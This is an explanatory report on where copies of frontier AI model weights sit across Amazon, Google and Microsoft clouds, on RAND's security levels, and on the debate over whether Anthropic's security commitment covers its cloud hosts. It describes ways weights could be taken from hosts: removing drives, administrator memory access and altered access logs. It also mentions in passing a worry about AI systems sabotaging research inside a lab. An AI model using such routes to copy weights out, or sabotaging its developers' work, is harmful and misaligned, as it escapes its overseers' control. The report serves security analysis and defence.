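# Frontier AI model weights held in clouds, government facilities and overseas data centers run by others

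## Model weights, their copies and who controls them

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their customers almost never receive the model itself, but send requests over the internet and get answers back. The model runs in a data center that often belongs to someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company that resells the model, a government that wants it on its own network, or an operator abroad. Each arrangement puts a copy of the model's weights, the developer's most valuable file, in a building run by another organization, the host. Whether selling widely makes a developer harder to secure depends a good deal on how many copies the business needs and what it means to control one.

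### What the file is and what a thief could do with it

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. Training software adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs fit its data. After that they stay fixed, and they contain the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that inference, or running the finished model to answer requests, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nearly all the expense therefore comes before the file exists, and someone who steals the file avoids that expense.

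According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights would need only two more things to run it, computing hardware and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights. In practice, the thief would therefore need hardware and perhaps some engineering time to write software that runs the model efficiently, but not the developer's cooperation. The same is true of models with published weights, such as *Kimi K3* from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its page lists a commercial Dell server with Nvidia chips as a compatible machine, and anyone who downloads the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot's servers.

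The file is large by office standards and small by those of a data center. Take a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) and store each in one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A single laptop drive can hold a terabyte of weights. The one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 is close to that size, at 958.52 gigabytes according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Developers can also store weights less precisely to save space. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take about 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Developers of closed models mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so a terabyte is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for those models.

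The size of model weights also offers some protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving it out unnoticed is harder than moving a small file. RAND proposes limiting how much data can leave the machines, for instance to one gigabyte a month per researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy out a terabyte, and fifty acting together would need 20 months. RAND warns against relying too much on such calculations. A four-bit copy works decently and is half the size. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. With both reductions, the fifty researchers would need about ten weeks, which is why RAND wants a wide margin.

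A limit of this kind protects only the network connection, though. It does nothing to stop someone who can remove a drive from a rack, and little to stop someone who administers the machine that enforces the limit.

### Why every site that runs the model needs a copy

To produce a token, processors combine the input with the weights, layer by layer, so they need the weights in nearby memory. Keeping the only copy in a vault and sending the weights out on demand would be too slow. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or about 52 gigabytes, which would take about four seconds to send over a network link of 100 gigabits per second. A site also cannot store only a fixed part of the file, because the next token may use different experts.

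*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists inference beside training among the activities that require direct access to the weights. A developer that serves a model from ten sites has at least ten copies of the weights, and probably more, since a busy site runs the same model on many groups of machines at once. Encryption protects the copies in storage and in transit. But the processor works on decrypted weights, and only special hardware features, known as confidential computing, can hide those from whoever operates the machine.

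### Access, possession and the models nobody sells

When a customer has access to a model only through an interface, the developer, or a host acting for it, can monitor requests, refuse some and close the account. These controls don't apply to someone who has the weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many safeguards are part of the weights themselves, and an adversary who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that stolen weights pose similar risks to published ones, except that closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or business to lose.

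The separation between using a model and holding its weights is not complete. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices that turn tokens into numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model that way, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation, which means training a new model on another's answers, produces an imitation. Customers can use either technique without holding a copy of the weights file, so the number of customers is different from the number of exposure points (places or organizations through which someone could take the weights), and a developer may have a million customers but three hosts.

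A developer also does not have to distribute every model it has. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service through a public interface, and installation at a separate organization that runs the model independently. Only the last two serve customers, so a stronger model that the company has not put on sale can stay on a few systems. This may matter more over time, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from automating research inside the laboratory. Their draft puts development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, and confines each enclave that holds weights to a single facility.

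This reduces the risk but leaves two gaps. A developer that trains in rented data centers already has its unreleased weights in someone else's building, and an unreleased model is often the developer's next product a few months before its release.

### Four kinds of control over a copy

"Control" of a copy runs together several powers that different parties can hold.

The building's owner decides who can enter, and a person with physical access can remove a drive or tamper with a machine. RAND says that, at the middle of its security scale, the developer or a high-end security firm should guard the site, and it explicitly excludes the building's owner from that role.

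Whoever administers the machines can log in at a level below the developer's software, install updates and, unless special hardware prevents it, read the machines' memory. A large cloud company administers its machines at many sites through a control plane, which is a set of central software and accounts. A thief who took over the right account might not need physical access to the machines.

An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the decryption keys, and whoever holds the keys can refuse to unlock it on a new machine. This protection weakens once the model is running, because the weights are then in memory in usable form, and being the machine's administrator matters more than holding the keys. RAND's experts also described "break glass" access, which gives some technical or legal staff emergency rights to the keys. RAND worries about this access because it bypasses so many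 other defenses.

A state can use the law to command whoever holds the other powers. It can order an owner or administrator to open a system, or it can send soldiers. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes both covert cooperation by a company's leaders and military takeover. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret. Where intelligence services use state power on their own soil, RAND expects a company to have a "significantly harder time". Two states may have a claim on the same copy if the building is in one and the host has its headquarters in the other.

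Few of the contracts are public, so the following is the likely pattern, inferred from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Building | Machines | Keys | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents machines | Landlord or cloud company | Owner runs the hardware, developer the software on top | Developer can keep them | Often the developer's home state alone |
| Cloud company resells the model | Cloud company | Cloud company | Depends on the contract | Cloud company's home state and each country where it runs the model |
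| Installation on a customer's premises | Customer | Customer, perhaps with the developer's staff | Customer, if the site is air-gapped | The customer's state, which may itself be the customer |
| Hosting abroad | Local owner | Local operator or a foreign cloud company | Developer or cloud company can keep them | The host country's, on top of the home state's |

A developer that rents servers from a cloud company gives up the least control, though the cloud company controls physical access to the machines. Installing a model on a customer's premises can mean giving up all control, including the encryption keys, because an air-gapped machine cannot contact the developer for authorization each time it starts. Hosting the weights abroad brings them under a second government's jurisdiction but need not change who administers the systems. These arrangements can also be combined, as when a cloud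 company resells a model from a data center that it leases in a third country.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating a copy's security comes from the same 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system should stop.

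| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year |
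| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND defines its higher security levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system need only be one for which that claim is plausible. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale includes insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND's standard example of an insider is the developer's own employee, so it is unclear how the scale treats a host's staff.

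RAND meant its security levels as calibration and said they were neither a standard nor a compliance regime. They have since become common terms, though people use them loosely. Google DeepMind's safety framework assigns numbered security levels to dangerous capabilities, such as level 2 for a first threshold of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes these levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, which refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its specific measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls that qualifier vague. The criticism has some merit, because two companies could both cite SL3 and take quite different measures.

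Others are turning the security levels into engineering requirements. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that acknowledges security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI in its draft. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an adversary with a thousand experts and up to a billion dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level scheme to research know-how, which cannot be secured as a single file. Official standards lag behind. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, includes talks on an "SL3 Standard" from RAND and on the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026), but NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still an initial public draft at the time. IFP,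 a think tank, still recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

### The advice to keep copies few

RAND (2024) lists centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems among its urgent priorities, because a thief needs only one copy and will pick the worst-guarded. It cites Uber as a precedent, where attackers found user data in backups outside the main, better-protected environment. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that AI developers' weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

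At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, though it gives no figure. It allows separate copies for training, research and production. At most 20people should be able to make copies, and each new full copy, such as one for a new data center, should require approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Developers can still use cloud companies. RAND thinks that organizations at the bottom of the scale gain protection simply by using them, and it accepts the guarding at standard cloud data centers as good enough for SL2. At SL3, the weights should sit on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service, and on devices that no other organization shares. Suppliers whose staff could reach the weights must match the developer's own security, and no third-party service may have access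 to the weights. Read literally, that last condition would seem to prevent a cloud company from running the model as a service of its own.

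## How Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other companies' models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to models that other companies developed. Customers send their requests to the cloud company and pay through their ordinary cloud bill. In some of these services, the cloud company runs the model itself, using weights the developer has provided. In others, the developer runs the model, while the cloud company handles logins and billing and sometimes also supplies the machines. Product names do little to distinguish these arrangements. Anthropic's Claude models are sold in two ways on each of the three clouds, and who can access the weights depends on the offering.

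### Amazon Bedrock and "zero operator access"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and others through a service called Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the weights and the software that runs them into a deployment account, an isolated part of the cloud with its own machines and permissions. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each developer's models have a dedicated account that the developer cannot access. Poolside, which develops coding models, says the models in these accounts are encrypted in storage.

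A customer's request travels over AWS's own network to the machines that run the model, and the answer comes back the same way, without the developer's involvement. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

Most of this protects the customer. A hospital can send patient records to Claude on Bedrock, and Anthropic cannot read them. For the weights, the same lockout is if anything a disadvantage, since Anthropic cannot log in to see who has accessed them and presumably has to rely on what AWS tells it. Separate accounts do help developers, because a mistake with one company's model need not expose another's. Encryption in storage protects the weights against someone who steals a drive. But these measures do not remove the risk from AWS's own administrators, who run the accounts.

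For other companies' models, AWS has a design it calls zero operator access. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a December 2025 AWS post, explains how it works in Mantle, a newer engine for running models on Bedrock. No AWS employee can sign in to the underlying machines, because AWS leaves out the usual tools for doing so, such as Secure Shell and serial consoles. Staff administer the system through automated processes instead. Every software update needs a verified signature before it can run. The services that handle the weights and prompts must also pass attestation, in which a security chip signs a report of what software the machine is running.

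AWS refers only to customer data in its promise and mentions weights just once in the post, in the sentence on attestation. In practice the measures protect both, because someone who cannot sign in to a machine cannot copy prompts or weights from it. But AWS writes the software and approves the updates, so an insider who got a malicious update approved would not need to sign in. AWS does not say in the post whether developers can check the attestation themselves, who holds the keys to the stored weights, or what protects a model between its delivery and when Mantle loads it. It also does not mention the people who service the hardware.

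It is also unclear how much of Bedrock has these protections. Customers reach Mantle through its own endpoint, or network address, and AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints* lists that endpoint in 14 of 34 regions. (A region is a group of data centers in one area that a cloud company offers as a single location.) According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest and strongest Claude models, are available only through Bedrock's other endpoint. These differences may not reflect a gap in protection, because AWS could run the same engine behind both endpoints, and it applies the phrase "zero operator access" to Bedrock as a whole.

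According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, zero operator access is "subject to" checks for misuse, which vary by model. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any that an automatic filter flags. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review as a condition of selling their models on Bedrock, but AWS does the reviewing and the developer sees none of the content.

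This exception concerns customers' data and doesn't give anyone the weights, but it does move the power to monitor for misuse from the developer to the host.

### Google's Agent Platform

Google sells access to models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI, a name that still appears in its documentation. Google both develops and hosts its own Gemini models, so selling them more widely may add sites but doesn't require another company to host them. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* lists two outside developers in its partner table, Anthropic and Mistral. OpenAI appears only in the table of open models, with two models whose weights are already public and so don't need to be stolen.

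Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* confirms that Google runs the standard version of Claude on this platform. Larbi and Nardini (2026), who work for Google, write in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* that Google provides the machines, adds more as demand grows, spreads requests among them and switches to others when some fail. Google needs usable copies of the weights to do this. Larbi and Nardini also list security features that protect what customers send, including access roles, logs and a network perimeter that customers can draw around their resources to keep data from leaking out. They do not mention an equivalent of Mantle's restrictions on administrators.

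### OpenAI and Claude on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, on machines in its Azure cloud, and sells them as its own service. OpenAI's position is roughly the same as Anthropic's on Bedrock, except that Microsoft also has long-term rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models until it gave that up in April 2026. It keeps a non-exclusive license, which runs through 2032 under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. OpenAI therefore probably could not withdraw its weights from Microsoft just because it no longer trusted Azure's security.

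Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers customers of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, two hosting options, both operated by Anthropic. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs Claude on Azure machines. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", Microsoft handles login and billing, but Anthropic runs Claude on its own infrastructure, so Microsoft need not hold any weights.

Seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry are available on Azure machines, all from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. The Fable models, and the Mythos models that Anthropic restricts to approved customers, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's strongest models are therefore sold through Microsoft, apparently without Microsoft hosting them for that purpose. Microsoft's role in hosting them is uncertain because Anthropic does not say in the guide who owns the buildings behind "Anthropic infrastructure",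 and developers may rent their infrastructure from cloud companies.

The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Service | Who runs the model | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, with an exception for older workspaces |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google |
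| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, owner of the buildings not stated |

### Services that the developer runs inside a cloud

Anthropic's own services inside AWS and Google Cloud are recent. It launched Claude Platform on AWS in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the software that runs the model on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic operates it on the new platform and AWS handles identity checks and billing. AWS still controls the building and hardware that hold the copy of the model.

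The location of the machines has already changed once. When the service launched in May, Anthropic told customers in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that it processed their data outside AWS's boundary. According to its current documentation, the computation runs on AWS machines, though it may still run elsewhere for workspaces (a customer's project areas) created before September 18, 2026. A count of copies on AWS machines based on the May announcement would therefore have been wrong by autumn, even though the product's name had not changed.

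Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes a similar pair of versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. The version Anthropic manages also runs on Google's machines.

A developer worried about its weights seems better off running the service itself, because fewer of the host's staff then need to deal with the model. Some customers, however, want the host to run it. Anthropic directs organizations to Bedrock if they need certain US government security approvals or need AWS to be the only company handling their data. As a result, the customers most concerned about confidentiality tend to choose the version that gives the host the most control over the weights.

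### What a list of regions says about copies

Cloud companies publish tables of the regions from which customers can send requests to each model. The machine that processes a request may be on another continent, so the number of regions listed is not the number of copies of the weights.

AWS is the most informative of the three. In AWS's *Regional availability by models*, it distinguishes three ways of handling a request. "In-Region" requests never leave the region the customer picked. "Geographic" requests may go to other regions within an area such as the United States, the EU or Japan. "Global" requests may go to any ordinary commercial region in the world. For Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most work, the table has 35 regions. Sorted by the most local service on offer, they look like this:

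| Most local service for Claude Opus 5.5 | Regions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In the region itself | 4 | Northern Virginia, London, Melbourne, GovCloud (US-West) |
| Rerouted within a geography | 16 | Ohio, Oregon, Frankfurt, Ireland, Tokyo |
| Worldwide routing only | 15 | Singapore, Mumbai, São Paulo, UAE, Bahrain |

The four regions with local service must each have the weights. (AWS's table of endpoints shows no Mantle endpoint in Melbourne, although the Opus 5.5 entry requires one, so one of the two tables is probably out of date.) At least one of Tokyo and Osaka must have a fifth copy, because AWS promises to keep some requests from both within Japan, even though neither offers local service. The EU very likely has another copy. There is slight doubt because Anthropic lists London in the same routing group as Frankfurt and Paris, so on a strict reading London's copy might serve them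 all.

That leaves at least five regions, or six with the EU, and at most 35 if AWS serves the model only from regions where AWS also sells it. These figures count regions, and a busy region may hold many copies of the model.

Any figure within that range is a guess. A region that doesn't offer a model locally may still hold its weights, because it may handle requests rerouted from other regions. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* shows this for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. Under the American routing option, a request sent from Ohio could go to Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, while one sent from Oregon could go only to Northern Virginia or Oregon. For Claude Sonnet 4, another older model, AWS listed all of its commercial regions as possible destinations under worldwide routing. Taken literally, that would put a copy of Sonnet 4 in every one of them, but the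 list seems to describe where requests are allowed to go rather than where the weights are stored.

Amazon's own Nova Pro model has local service in the UAE, so AWS has machines there that can run a large model. Opus 5.5 has only worldwide routing there, and the table doesn't show whether a customer in Dubai, who may get answers from Europe or from within the country, is served locally.

On AWS, Claude Opus 5 has local service in seven regions, Opus 5.5 in four, and the stronger Fable 5.1 in just one, GovCloud (US-West), although 35 regions offer it. AWS gives no reason, but either caution about the strongest weights or a shortage of the chips that run them would explain the pattern. The AWS table rarely establishes where a model runs, but it does for Mythos 5, which AWS offers in Northern Virginia with no rerouting. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is available from 33 regions and has local service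 in none, so the public record does not show how many sites run it.

OpenAI's models on Bedrock are also moving toward rerouting requests between regions. At first, Bedrock processed requests to these models in the customer's chosen region. By August 2026, it could also reroute requests for three of the GPT-5.6 models to other regions within a set geography, according to *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*.

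Google reveals less about where it runs models. It has a worldwide endpoint, endpoints for the United States and the EU, and endpoints for single regions, but Claude models newer than Sonnet 4.6 are not available on the single-region endpoints. For those newer models, readers can infer only that Google has at least one copy in the United States and one in the EU. Google tells customers that they "can't control or know" which region handles a request to the worldwide endpoint. Requests to a single-region endpoint may also be processed outside that region. Google promises that requests to us-central1 stay in the United States, but not that they stay in that region, and it gives no location guarantee for unlisted endpoints, such as those in the Middle East.

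The Azure region a customer chooses has not always determined where Claude runs. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer who asked in April 2026 that choosing Microsoft's Swedish or German region did not keep the computation in European data centers run by Azure, because the models ran on infrastructure that Anthropic managed. Claude has since become available on Azure machines, but the United States is the only location to which customers can restrict it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that there was still no European zone, and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, barred Claude in Foundry for that reason.

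That complaint is about the customer's data, but it also bears on the weights, because Anthropic would need a copy on European machines if customers could restrict Claude to them. Each promise to keep data in a place is also a commitment to keep weights there, so these promises are the best public evidence of where copies are. The sovereign clouds that some governments want would go further, putting the service, and therefore the weights it runs on, under one state's control.

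### OpenAI's move to Amazon

The biggest change of 2026 was the addition of OpenAI's models to Amazon's Bedrock. For the first three years of the AI boom, AWS customers who wanted OpenAI's newest models had to go to Microsoft. In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI agreed on a partnership worth up to $50 billion, which raised legal concerns at Microsoft over its exclusive rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. Microsoft gave up those rights in late April, and AWS announced the new models on Bedrock a day later.

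According to Amazon (2026), a limited preview opened on April 28, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 followed in June, and the three GPT-5.6 models followed on July 9. AWS added GPT-5.6 Cyber on August 11 for eligible customers only; OpenAI trained this model specifically for cybersecurity work (Amazon, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, became generally available on September 8 (Amazon, 2026). AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that Bedrock's own engine runs it.

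In less than five months, a second company went from a preview of OpenAI's models to running the best of them. OpenAI restricts who may use its cybersecurity model, and Anthropic restricts Mythos, but a model with very few approved users can still be stored on a cloud company's machines, where a thief could steal the weights without being an approved user.

Besides model weights, the deal covers a service sold on Bedrock for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. The service relies on OpenAI's agent software, and AWS runs all the computation for it as well.

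### Why developers agree to resale

AI companies place copies of their most valuable file, the model weights, in the clouds of Amazon and Google, which also develop their own models. They do this largely because of how large companies buy software. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with a cloud company, and purchases through that cloud count toward the commitment. A company with money left to spend at Amazon has a strong reason to buy its AI there. All three clouds use this as a selling point. Amazon lets customers count their use of OpenAI's models toward existing AWS commitments, and Google Cloud does the same for Claude. Eligible customers can also use their Azure commitments for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*.

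Buying models through an existing cloud provider also saves paperwork, because approving a new supplier can take a large organization months and its cloud company is already approved. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom over the quality of the model. Microsoft has an interest in that diagnosis, but customer demand does seem real. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, as saying that customers had asked for OpenAI's models "for a really long time."

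Location is another reason. A bank or hospital may be required to keep its data in one country, or in systems that its auditors have already examined. A developer with a handful of sites cannot offer that everywhere, but a cloud company with dozens of regions can offer it in more places.

Cloud hosts also add computing capacity, since chips that can run the largest models are scarce and each host has its own supply. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Platform on AWS uses a separate pool of capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service, so they can switch when one is full. This means that AWS alone has at least two sets of Claude weights, one on machines where Anthropic runs the software and one on machines where AWS does.

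### Resale by hosts that already have the weights

Resale seems less risky because most resellers are companies whose machines the developer already uses. OpenAI has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for infrastructure from AWS, Azure and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere*, and AWS and Azure also resell its models. Amazon is also an investor in OpenAI. Anthropic has trained models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and it runs its own services on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's machines. If AWS already holds Claude's weights, offering Claude on Bedrock puts them at more sites but doesn't add another company that holds them.

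A reseller is not always a new exposure point, since it may already rent out the machines that hold the weights. But a host that starts running the model for resale also takes over the software, so more of its employees and systems are involved in handling the weights. Rented machines with strong enough isolation might still satisfy RAND's SL3 rule against third-party access to the weights, but a service like Bedrock seems to break it.

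Under the arrangements above, Amazon and Google run Claude Fable 5.2 themselves, while Microsoft sells it from machines that Anthropic operates. People disagree about whether executives at those hosts could take the weights, and whether Anthropic's security commitment is supposed to stop them.

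## The dispute over Anthropic's security commitment and its cloud hosts

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post on it called *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send a team to take Claude's weights from their own company's data centers, and that Anthropic had promised to be protected against such a team. Nobody alleged that a theft had happened. Two Anthropic employees, Jason Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, replied in the comments. They had to discuss in public which people at a host Anthropic's security standard was supposed to stop, and the answer was less clear than the policy had made it look.

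### What Anthropic had promised

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the early versions, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. One tier of those safeguards, ASL-3, has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on the tier below, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, so ASL-3 never covered every Claude model.

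Habryka's post concerned version 2.2 of the policy, in which Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed these attackers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, "corporate espionage teams", internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list did not include states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws. The policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard.

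Two other passages are relevant to hosts. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", so it could not apply a lower standard to a copy just because Amazon runs it. A footnote divides insiders into two kinds. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded from that promise "sophisticated" insiders, who have "persistent access" to those systems or can request temporary access.

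Anthropic added the second exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its version history, and the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft, and thought the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, the other capability that called for ASL-3 security, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company,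 which requires no theft.

This is a reasonable argument about a small number of people on one company's payroll. Anthropic did not mention hosts in it.

### Habryka's argument, step by step

Habryka began from the principle that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. The rest of his argument is a chain of claims, some considerably stronger than others.

| Step | What it rests on |
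|---|---|
| Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams | Documented: the policy's own words |
| The promise includes espionage teams at Anthropic's hosts | Habryka's reading of the policy, which Karnofsky disputed |
| Many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers hold Claude's weights | Inferred from lists of regions and a partnership announcement |
| With an executive's backing, a team at a host could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines | Inferred from how companies and data centers work |
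| A competent team with that access could extract the weights | Inferred, with some support from a paper by Anthropic |
| Anthropic is therefore probably in breach of its policy | Follows only if every step above holds |

On the second step, Habryka thought the big cloud companies did not fall under the exemption for about ten very capable non-state groups. A host's team would not need a novel attack, because it could physically access the machines. If Amazon and Google were skilled enough to count, he doubted that anyone could keep the list of equally skilled organizations to ten.

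The third step of Habryka's argument was weaker than he suggested, because he treated the regions where Claude was on sale as places that held its weights. That inference was probably wrong for Microsoft at the time. He posted on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, and assumed that the weights would go to many Microsoft data centers. Five months later, Claude in Foundry was still running on infrastructure that Anthropic managed. These weaknesses don't defeat the argument, which needs only one suitable data center at one host.

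For the fourth step, Habryka imagined an executive ordering small changes to the access logs, or having staff redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or access logs that the host could not alter. Even with both, Anthropic would struggle to verify the host's claims about where the servers were. He was guessing, but it is hard to see how a tenant could rule such things out.

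On extraction, Habryka argued that it is generally difficult to protect a running machine from someone who can open it up. He also cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which describes the measures needed to provide that protection. He wrote that most of them were not standard practice in data centers, and he took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not meet all of its recommendations. This last claim rests on an inference about why Anthropic published the paper, and a company may publish a proposal for many reasons.

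His conclusion was narrower than the title suggests. He objected that Anthropic seemed to be breaking a specific promise. He did not find the hosting arrangements especially reckless, and he wrote that he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. In the comments, he suggested that poor security might discourage companies from racing, since rivals could steal the result of an expensive training run. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centers were so much less secure than the other two companies' that many attackers without a state's capabilities could now reach the weights. He said he was "really not confident" of this, and he offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

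### Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the hosts Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

If true, this fully answers one possible charge, that Anthropic was applying a weaker standard in the cloud, which the clause on third-party environments was meant to prevent. It also fits what the company had published six months earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats the company had considered and requires partners to implement "equivalent security controls", including multi-party code review, audit logging, penetration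 testing and protections against insider threats.

Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even if high-level executives were behind the attempt. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 14 update addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders, and added some comments off the record. Anthropic's position was therefore consistent, since the same standard applied everywhere and did not cover the people Habryka was worried about.

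Karnofsky said explicitly that Habryka's scenario was out of scope for the policy. He also found it odd, because he did not think these companies had teams assigned to steal from partners with executive approval. Nor did he expect executives to agree to such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. At the level of capability AI had then, his main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to address it. A theft by Google would give Claude to a company that already had a frontier model, which would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic but would do little to help a terrorist.

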